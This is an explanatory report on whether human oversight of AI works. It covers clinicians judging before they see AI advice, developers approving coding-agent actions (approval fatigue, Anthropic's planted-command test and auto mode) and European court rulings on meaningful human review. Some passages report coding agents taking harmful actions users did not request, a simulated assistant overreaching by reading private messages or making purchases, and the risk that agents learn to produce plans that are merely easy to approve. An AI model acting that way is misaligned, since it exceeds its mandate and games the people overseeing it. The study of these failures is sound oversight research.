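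The advantage shrinks when problems are rare. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Only 7% of the findings were present, and the form had "no" filled in for every finding by default. A vet who accepted every default without looking at the X-rays would have been 93% accurate, while the participants were 90% to 91% accurate. Better evidence that they looked is that those who judged before seeing the AI's answers found 83% of the findings present and hardly changed their answers afterwards. A hospital that wants to use first judgements as evidence of attention should leave the form blank and count hits and false alarms separately.

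A reviewer can also get her first judgement from another AI on her phone, as some survey workers probably do.

### Whether judging first catches more errors

Judging first didn't help in the heart-sound study. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but in the last block the people who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the other group. That gap has a standard error of about seven points, so it is weak evidence that judging first does harm. It is still a poor result for a method that was supposed to help most when the AI was failing.

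Other researchers have had better results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier experiments, one by Green and Chen and one by Buçinca and colleagues, in which judging first helped lay people. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared judging first with seeing the AI's advice first, in a study of 70 US physicians with a version of GPT-4 they had instructed to discuss cases with doctors.

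| Study | Participants and task | Effect of judging first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green and Chen | Lay people predicting defendants' behaviour before trial | Highest accuracy of the conditions compared |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Lay people finding the main source of carbohydrate in a meal | Better answers when the AI was wrong |
| Agudo and colleagues | Lay people judging guilt from witness statements | Better before they saw wrong advice, no reliable advantage afterwards |
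| Fogliato and colleagues | Veterinary radiologists reading X-rays | Slightly better when the AI was wrong, slightly worse when it was right |
| Everett and colleagues | Physicians diagnosing written cases | No significant difference in overall score (82% against 85%) |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Physicians and students classifying heart sounds | No overall benefit, and worse in the last block |

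Part of the disagreement comes from when researchers measure accuracy. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, 74 people judged a case before seeing the AI's assessment, which was wrong. At first, 49 of them were right, but only 32 were right after seeing the assessment. Ten gave the AI's verdict, so the remaining 32 must have chosen the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. A study that measured only the first answers would have reported a large benefit from judging first.

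People also differ in how readily they give up a first answer. The vets changed theirs in only 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. They had a median of nine years' experience and were doing their usual job. The heart-sound participants included many beginners, rated their own skill as middling and had heard that the AI was 96% accurate. Agudo and colleagues mention another experiment in which people who learned that a program was right only 68% of the time seldom changed their predictions to match it. The stated accuracy may therefore matter more than the order of the steps, but none of these experiments varied both.

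Holding on to a first answer has a cost when the AI is good. On the findings that radiologists usually agree about, the vets who judged first were four percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong and two points less accurate when it was right. If those small differences are real, judging first improves overall accuracy only when

4 × error rate > 2 × (1 − error rate)

which means that the AI has to be wrong more than a third of the time. A hospital might accept lower overall accuracy in order to catch more of the AI's errors, but few would buy a system that bad.

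In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI was strong and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so the trial provides little evidence about whether doctors catch mistakes. When the AI received a physician's answers before producing its own list, that list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI has partly repeated what she told it. To keep both opinions independent, the software has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

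### Using the record to check the system

Even where having doctors answer before they see the AI's advice doesn't improve decisions, a record of their first answers helps explain missed errors. If a doctor's first answer was also wrong, she may not have been paying attention, or she may have lacked the knowledge. If her first answer was right and she changed it, she had done the work but wrongly trusted the AI over her own judgment. More pressure to pay attention wouldn't help her, but telling her how accurate the AI currently is might.

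First judgements can also reveal that the AI is failing even when no individual doctor notices. A doctor who is right 80% of the time will disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time in about 26% of cases, again assuming that their mistakes are unrelated. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, they will disagree in 44%. Over ten recordings, disagreements would rise from about three to about four, which hardly anyone would notice. At a hospital that processes 1,000 recordings a week, they would rise from about 260 to about 440.

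Schlicker and colleagues likewise argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to detect malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once. A jump in disagreements wouldn't prove that the AI was at fault, since a new group of doctors or a different mix of patients could also cause one. The hospital would have to get independent diagnoses for a sample of the disputed recordings to find out whether the doctors or the AI had been right.

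## Coding agents: what approval clicks are worth

A developer who works with a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code, may have to make hundreds of judgements a day, each with a single click, while a doctor who checks AI advice makes only a few an hour. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, published figures on how much developers catch with those clicks and announced that it would stop asking for most of them by default.

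### How an agent asks for permission

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode, in which Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer's operating system. A request goes through these steps:

1. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug.
2. The agent chooses an action, such as deleting a folder of old files.
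3. The software compares the action with the developer's rules. A deny rule blocks it, and an allow rule lets it through.
4. If no rule applies, the software shows the command and waits.
5. The developer approves it, refuses it, or approves it and tells the software not to ask again about commands of that kind.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, mentions hundreds of approval prompts per session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, and clicking becomes a habit, like a train driver's response to the warning horn.

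A developer can read an approval prompt carefully and still not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a script called setup.py. The command looks routine, but the prompt shows only the script's name, and approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Many developers turn off some or all approval prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had either switched the prompts off at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. Clicking "don't ask again" out of fatigue does more damage than an ordinary approval, because it also approves commands that the developer will never see. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software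 practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

### 97% of prompts and 39% of plans

Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. But when the agent presented a plan for approval, they rejected 39% of them.

| | Permission prompt | Plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it appears | Before a single action | Before the work starts |
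| What the developer usually sees | A command on one line | The intended steps in ordinary language |
| What a refusal does | Stops one action | Sends the agent back to revise |
| Share refused | 3% | 39% |

The plan figure suggests that users don't simply defer to the AI, since if they did, they would accept its plans too. Anthropic takes the difference between the two percentages as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may well be right, but the difference isn't enough to establish it.

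Most commands are harmless, as Anthropic acknowledges, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plans are more likely to need changes, because a developer can dislike a plan that contains no mistakes. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who described going back and forth with the agent over a plan until it matched what they wanted. Some of the 39% must be this kind of negotiation rather than error correction.

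The developers in those interviews also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Someone who has just corrected a plan may approve the agent's commands without scrutiny because they seem to follow from the plan. This shortcut is reasoned, but it fails when the agent departs from the plan.

The two screens also differ in what they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command, while the most informative displays come with plans and file edits. People may reject plans more often because they can understand them.

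To separate inattention from these other explanations, somebody had to show people a command that they ought to refuse.

### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

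The testers refused the command 143 times (13.6%), with a 95% interval of about 11.5% to 15.7%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a second AI model that automatically reviews the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 (89%). The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the refusals and blocks overlapped.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
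| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As a second barrier behind the automatic check, the testers would have stopped only six more commands (the middle column), raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. They caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it let through, perhaps because the same commands were hard for both.

The catch rates need to be read alongside false-alarm rates. Anthropic had earlier tested a version of its check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers. If they refused harmless commands about as often as ordinary users refuse prompts (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

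Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is probably the main cause, since detection consistently falls when people watch for rare events over long periods. But each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the experimenters chose at random when the command appeared, the testers who had already reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

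### What one test per person can't show

The 13.6% is the rate for the whole group, so it doesn't show how much individual testers differed. There would be about 143 catches if every tester had a 13.6% chance of noticing, but also if about one tester in seven always noticed and the rest never did.

A second dangerous command would have distinguished the two workforces. About 19 of the 1,053 testers would catch both commands in the first workforce, compared with 143 in the second. The difference matters to an employer, who could find an attentive minority and give them the risky work only in the second workforce.

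For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether any one tester was paying attention. A tester who caught the planted command may have just happened to be looking then, and one who missed it may have read the 40 commands before it. Judging individual testers would take many more planted commands for each, just as judging an airport screener takes many tests.

### How far the result applies

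The setting could have raised or lowered the catch rate. Testers who knew they were being evaluated had a reason to be careful, but they weren't working on their own code and would lose nothing if a command destroyed it. Some may have correctly assumed that no command could do harm in an environment built for a study. Approving a command for that reason isn't inattention, though it would be odd if that belief became so much more common after 50 prompts.

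Anthropic also had a stake in the result, because it was deciding whether to replace the prompts with its own automatic check. It published the result when it announced that decision. The result is more credible because Anthropic used an outside vendor and testers who didn't know what was being measured. But Anthropic chose the commands, and a catch rate depends heavily on how obvious the danger is.

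Still, developers working on their own projects would have to be six and a half times as good as the testers to match the automatic check on these commands.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker because users chose which mode to work in. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But if users kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends, those sessions would contain more serious harm even if people reviewed actions better than the automatic check did.

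Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much higher catch rate in an independent experiment. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required.

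These participants saw only 18 prompts, each in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Anthropic's testers had one bad command among many, so the two rates don't measure the same thing. Together, though, they suggest that people can do much better than 13.6% when prompts are few and readable and there is often something to refuse. The last condition is the hardest to reproduce because a good agent rarely proposes something that should be refused.

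### Careful with the code, careless with the actions

Developers can also check an agent by reading the code it has written, but an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about reviewing code and approving actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

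Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but it gives companies little reason to expect that a warning will solve the problem. The figures are self-reported, and some developers will have overstated how careful they are.

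An eye-tracking experiment shows how reviewers' accounts of their own thoroughness can mislead. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 software practitioners four files to review and labelled parts of the code as AI-generated, although humans had written all of it. Reviewers looked at the labelled parts for longer, by as much as 60% in one complex passage, and many said they had reviewed them more thoroughly. But their eyes still moved in jumps of the same length, which the researchers interpret as no change in thoroughness.

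The files contained deliberate faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone found them. The extra time may reflect useful thought or just unease about the label.

The amount of code limits how carefully a reviewer can check it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. A reviewer who spent an entire 40-hour week reading 20,000 lines would have to read more than eight lines a minute.

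### Replace the prompts or redesign them

Anthropic concluded that software should take over routine approvals. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans have started in "auto mode", where the automatic check reviews actions and the developer sees few prompts. In October it announced the same default for most of its other apps.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, start from the same approval fatigue and reach a different conclusion. They argue that people fail as overseers largely because the tools give them an impossible job, so developers and employers should change the job. Among other things, they propose that

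- the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all its changes together, in place of a prompt for each step
- the overseer records a view before seeing the agent's recommendation
- people take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI
- employers plant known errors, and a missed one leads to a break or retraining.

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. This can happen in Claude Code's auto mode. If the automatic check on the agent's actions blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the developer for approval. The developer may have been doing something else for an hour and now has to judge an agent whose actions keep getting blocked.

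Mitchell and colleagues also warn that companies may use approvals to train the next version of an agent. If a tired reviewer's click counts as a sign of good work, the agent could learn to produce plans and summaries that are easy to approve.

Neither side supports a prompt for every command, and Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks and fewer, better-chosen decisions. The two sides disagree about whether a person who gets fewer and clearer requests will attend to them. Anthropic's experiment doesn't settle this, because it compared the company's check only with the existing prompts.

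Yan found no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. In a second group, an automatic reviewer approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unwanted ones. Participants approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the group that had to decide on every action, though the difference may be due to chance. A third group wrote rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. All three groups felt highly in control, so you couldn't tell from users' satisfaction that a redesign had failed.

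For routine commands, the case for replacement is therefore stronger, though replacement has drawbacks. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automatic reviewers that gave them little visibility or control. Anthropic wrote that the first version of its own check was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A redesigned approval step is most useful for those few decisions.

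### What people still do, and how to check it

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky and reversible an action is, because nobody can approve every step of a long task. In a tool like Claude Code, several such points remain after the approval prompts are gone, and each needs a different test of whether the overseer was paying attention.

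| What the person still does | What the log can show | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sets limits in advance | The rules in force | Try a forbidden action in a safe copy of the system |
| Approves the plan | Approval, or requested changes | Plant a harmful step in a plan |
| Interrupts the agent | When, and with what instruction | Replay a past session that went wrong |
| Decides when the check is stuck | The answer | Mix in dangerous requests that can't run |
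| Reviews the finished code | Comments and approval | Plant a real defect from the past |

Limits on what an agent can do are the easiest to verify, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic says Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode, even when the user has turned off the prompts. An auditor can therefore confirm that a rule blocks what it should without assessing the developer's attention.

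Interruptions are good evidence of attention, since the developer has to notice something before objecting to it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, compared with beginners, experienced users more often let the agent run without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often. A session without interruptions is as ambiguous as a low override rate. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents work, though they mostly gave the agents small tasks.

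Plans are the most promising place for planted tests. People already push back on them, and an experimenter can use Anthropic's method of changing only the text on the screen, so that an approval triggers no action. The tests would accumulate slowly, because a developer who approves five plans a day, with a harmful step planted in one out of 20, would see one test every four working days.

Many companies would first have to start keeping records. Only 20% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues said they logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, nobody can later compare the plan a person approved with the actions the agent took.

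## European data protection law: courts that looked behind the signature

A company that keeps no record of what its reviewers did may have to convince a court that they did anything. Uber had to do this after it closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that two employees had to agree before it closed an account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown that a human played a real part in the decision.

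The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The word "solely" gives companies an incentive to claim that a human took part.

### What a company gains from a human reviewer

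A company may make a solely automated decision of this kind only if it needs the decision for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. These rules don't apply if a human took a meaningful part in the decision.

The company may also avoid having to explain its decision. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to information about the logic behind automated decisions, but the Amsterdam court held that this applies only to fully automated ones. Metikoš argues in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time", 2023) that the text also allows a broader reading. The Austrian regulator adopted that reading in 2020, when it granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

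Under the Amsterdam court's reading, people are entitled to know how the company reached its decision only if the human reviewer did nothing, but they need that information to show that the reviewer did nothing.

Regulators anticipated that companies would add a reviewer for show. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection regulators, adopted guidelines in 2017 and revised them in 2018. They warn that a company can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and set three conditions for a review to count:

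- it must be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture"
- the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision
- the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

An auditor can check a reviewer's authority and competence without watching her work, by looking at job descriptions, training records and whether the software lets her reject an output. It is harder to establish whether she considered the data in a particular case, because that depends on her attention.

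The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, tried to make the test more practical. The consultation draft of its *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. It gives the example of an algorithm that flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, even though a human would notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment that day. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still count as solely automated.

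A note that cites a fact the algorithm ignored, such as the "dentist's appointment" in this example, is good evidence that the reviewer looked at the case. But many files contain no such fact, and a careful reviewer of those files will leave the same record as a careless one.

The regulator published its final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

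### Uber's two reviewers

Uber's process began with software called ERAF, which applied dozens of rules to detect signs of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the case, Uber said that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's alert before confirming or ruling out fraud.

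In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that there was meaningful human intervention in Uber's decisions. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court relied on Uber's description of a specialised team whose two members had to agree.

The Court of Appeal wanted evidence of what the team had done. Its conclusions differed between the drivers.

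| | Drivers 1, 2 and 4 | Driver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uber's message | Alleged fraud, without details | Described the conduct |
| Contact before Uber closed the account | No evidence of any | A personal interview, which nobody disputed |
| The court's finding | Solely automated | Human intervention sufficiently plausible |
| Information about the decision | Uber wrongly refused it | Not enough to show a wrongful refusal |

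For drivers 1, 2 and 4, Uber didn't explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber claimed it investigated each case manually. The court held that Uber had not shown this review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent.

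Uber's protocols were weak evidence because Uber would have had the same ones whether or not its staff followed them. The unanimity rule has a similar weakness, since two people who approve everything without reading it will always agree.

The interview with driver 3 was better evidence, partly because the driver was there and could have told the court if Uber had invented it. An interview also lets a driver mention facts that the software doesn't have. But it doesn't show that the interviewer listened or was willing to change the decision. A company could meet this standard by having someone read every driver a short script over the phone.

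The judgment doesn't establish that the Kraków team was careless. Its members may have studied every file carefully without leaving any evidence that Uber could produce. Uber continued to insist that its decisions were based on human review, and told TaxiPoint that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers in very specific circumstances.

### Ola's automatic penalties

The same court ruled that day on a case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Part of the dispute concerned Ola's computers, which automatically imposed a financial penalty on a driver if they classified a ride as invalid. EU Law Analysis (2021) says the District Court found these penalties significant because they affected the drivers' rights under their contract. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful.

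When a computer imposes a penalty by itself, a court only has to decide whether the penalty is significant enough for Article 22 to apply, and doesn't have to work out what a reviewer was thinking.

On appeal, the Ola drivers also asked about the "fraud probability score" the company assigned them. According to Metikoš, the court granted most of the requests in the Uber and Ola cases. Both companies argued that the information would reveal trade secrets, but the court held that withholding all of it was neither proportionate nor necessary. The companies had to tell drivers which factors they had considered and roughly how much weight each had.

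The drivers won, but they didn't immediately get what they had asked for. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* records that in October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply, which cost the company €584,000 in penalty payments.

### Who had to prove what

In a Dutch civil case, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it. The Uber drivers claimed that no human had played a real part in the decision to close their accounts, but they had seen only the message announcing it, while Uber had the files, the logs and the reviewers.

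The court nevertheless ruled against Uber because the company's explanation was inadequate. Lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2023), a Leiden University blog, raise the question of whether one of the Amsterdam court's rulings of 4 April 2023 partly reversed the burden of proof. The ruling on the closed accounts may have done so, or it may have left the burden on the drivers but required Uber to support its denial with details that only Uber had. Article 5 of the GDPR supports this demand, because it requires companies to be able to show that they process personal data lawfully.

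Evidence of what a reviewer did is often inconclusive, and the result then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the person affected has to prove that the reviewer paid no attention, a company can protect itself by keeping few records. Missing records count against the company if it has to show that the review was real.

Several kinds of records could have helped Uber.

| Record | What it could have shown |
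| --- | --- |
| The files each reviewer opened before deciding | They at least had the evidence in front of them |
| A reason based on a fact missing from the software's alert | Someone looked beyond the alert |
| The share of alerts that the team dismissed | The team influenced outcomes in general |
| Each reviewer's answer before seeing the other's | The two people judged separately |
| The driver's reply, and what the team did to check it | Someone considered the driver's side |

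None of these would have been conclusive. If the team had dismissed 30 of every 100 alerts, for example, its work would clearly have made a difference overall, but it could still have approved the alert about driver 1 without reading it. A specific reason in driver 1's file would have been better evidence about that decision.

A reason that a reviewer wrote before closing the account is evidence of what she considered, but one she wrote after the driver sued may show only that she can construct a reason from the file.

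In their guidelines, the regulators tell companies to record in advance how much human involvement a process has and at what stage. That record helps an outsider check the design, but like Uber's protocols, it describes only what reviewers are supposed to do.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, examined a human decision without asking what the human had paid attention to. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Banks use its scores when deciding on loans.

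If the bank's refusal were the only step that counted as a decision, SCHUFA's score would be preparation, and Article 22 would not apply to it. The applicant would then have little protection, because the bank could say that a human made the decision and usually can't explain a score it didn't calculate. The court called this a "lacuna in legal protection", according to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*.

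The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Low scores had led the bank to refuse loans "in almost all cases".

This resembles a low override rate, which can't show on its own whether the bank's staff were diligent. But the court didn't need to know that, because when a clerk follows the score, the applicant depends on it just as much whether the clerk read the application carefully or not at all.

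A high refusal rate among applicants with low scores doesn't quite prove that the bank depends on the score, because these applicants often have debts that would lead a bank to refuse them anyway. A better test is to compare applicants just below the bank's cut-off with those just above it. Suppose the bank refuses 95% of the first group and 15% of the second. The two groups have almost the same finances, so the score probably accounts for most of the 80-percentage-point gap.

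Only the bank is likely to have the data for this comparison, but SCHUFA's duties under Article 22 depend on the result. The court also did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

It isn't clear how far the ruling applies to a company like Uber. If nearly every ERAF alert ended in a closed account, a driver could argue that the alert was the real decision, however carefully two employees reviewed it. But the court was considering a case with three parties, in which the agency calculated the score and a separate bank acted on it, whereas Uber both generated the alerts and acted on them.

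The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, recommends a similar approach in general. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that human supervision does not by itself make a decision non-automated. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is operating autonomously. It describes this as practical advice, not an interpretation of the law.

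In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human whose contribution a process needs to produce any decision from one who can intervene in a process that otherwise runs by itself. Article 22 is widely read as requiring the first kind, while they argue that the AI Act's oversight duty requires the second. A compulsory sign-off makes the human a "gate", however routine it has become. The signature can therefore mislead, because a bank clerk can be necessary for every loan decision without influencing which applicants get a loan.

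### The €825 million fine

In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers when it suspected fraud or their customer ratings were too low, and had automatically and permanently banned them if their ratings stayed low. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has since stopped the violations and appealed the fine.

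The French regulator, CNIL, cooperated on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention." The regulator handling the case therefore didn't have to distinguish an attentive reviewer from an inattentive one. A complete absence of review should be easier to prove than an inattentive review, because a system's design and logs can show that it blocks drivers without waiting for anyone's approval.

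Uber disputes part of the finding. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber said it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe losing their accounts over low ratings in 2021. If Uber shows on appeal that people reviewed those 126 cases, the court may have to decide whether the reviews were meaningful, as in 2023.

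Other authorities have also applied data protection law to automated scores. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* lists three examples:

- In September 2025 Austria's regulator ruled that automated credit scoring indicators were unlawful under Article 22.
- In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations.
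- In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

In the Dutch collective action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimants go further and argue that Uber also violates Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides without human intervention. These are only allegations so far. If they succeed, Uber could not realistically comply by having a person approve each fare, because passengers won't wait while someone considers it properly.

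### Britain's new test and the EU's proposed changes

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, so the result depends partly, as in SCHUFA, on how much of the outcome came from the machine. The Act also lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

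The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider other factors, and have the authority to go against it. A company can prove fairly easily that its reviewers have this authority, but to prove that they weighed up the recommendation, it needs the same kinds of evidence that Uber lacked.

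The Act also changes what a company gains by claiming that a human took part. For most personal data, British companies may now let a machine decide alone if they inform the people affected, let them respond and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. A company therefore risks less than before by admitting to full automation, but it can still try to avoid the safeguards by falsely claiming that a human reviewed the decision.

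The EU may loosen its rules as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus package. According to PPC Land, which still described this as a proposal in August 2026, the change would turn the right in Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also make clear that a company may rely on automation alone even if a human could have made the decision. Companies would then have less incentive to fake a human review, but some people who now get a real review would no longer get one.

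### Only the cases that someone brings

These cases take years to resolve. Uber closed the British drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2020 and lost on appeal in 2023. The French drivers complained to CNIL in 2020, the fine came six years later, and the appeal is still pending. A May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled or companies were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR.

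Many people also don't know they have anything to complain about. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention when an automated system decides about them. Those who do know may see an employee's name on the decision letter and assume the employee read their file.

A court then sees mostly the records that the company chose to keep. The Amsterdam judgment gives companies a reason to keep better records, but also to produce ones that only look good, such as a standard paragraph of "reasons" that software inserts into every file. A judge with one driver's file can't easily spot this, but a regulator with access to 1,000 files would see the same paragraph in all of them.

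Regulators can also act before anyone sues. In August 2025 the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the minister responsible for the tax authority and urged that the authority plan how to check its automated selection tools against Article 22 (*Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, 2025). At that stage, an organisation can still start recording which of a tool's selections its staff reject, and why.

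## The EU AI Act: can effective oversight be tested?

Courts usually examine a human review only after someone has lost an account, a loan or an insurance payment, but the EU's AI Act sets duties that companies must meet before anyone complains. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring, lending and education, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer who is merely present would not be enough. But the Act contains no measure of effectiveness, so an auditor has to find one elsewhere.

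### What Articles 14 and 26 require

The Act divides responsibility between a system's provider, which develops it and puts it on the market, and its deployer, which uses it. Article 14 mainly concerns the provider. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, has five paragraphs:

1. The provider must design the system, including its screens and controls, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
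2. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee.
3. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.
4. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to understand and monitor the system, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely.
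5. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera to a database, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. Deployers must also monitor the system, report serious risks and suspend its use if necessary.

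| Duty | Who has it | Design or people? | What a log could show |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enable overseers to understand the system and its outputs | Provider | Both | Someone opened the instructions |
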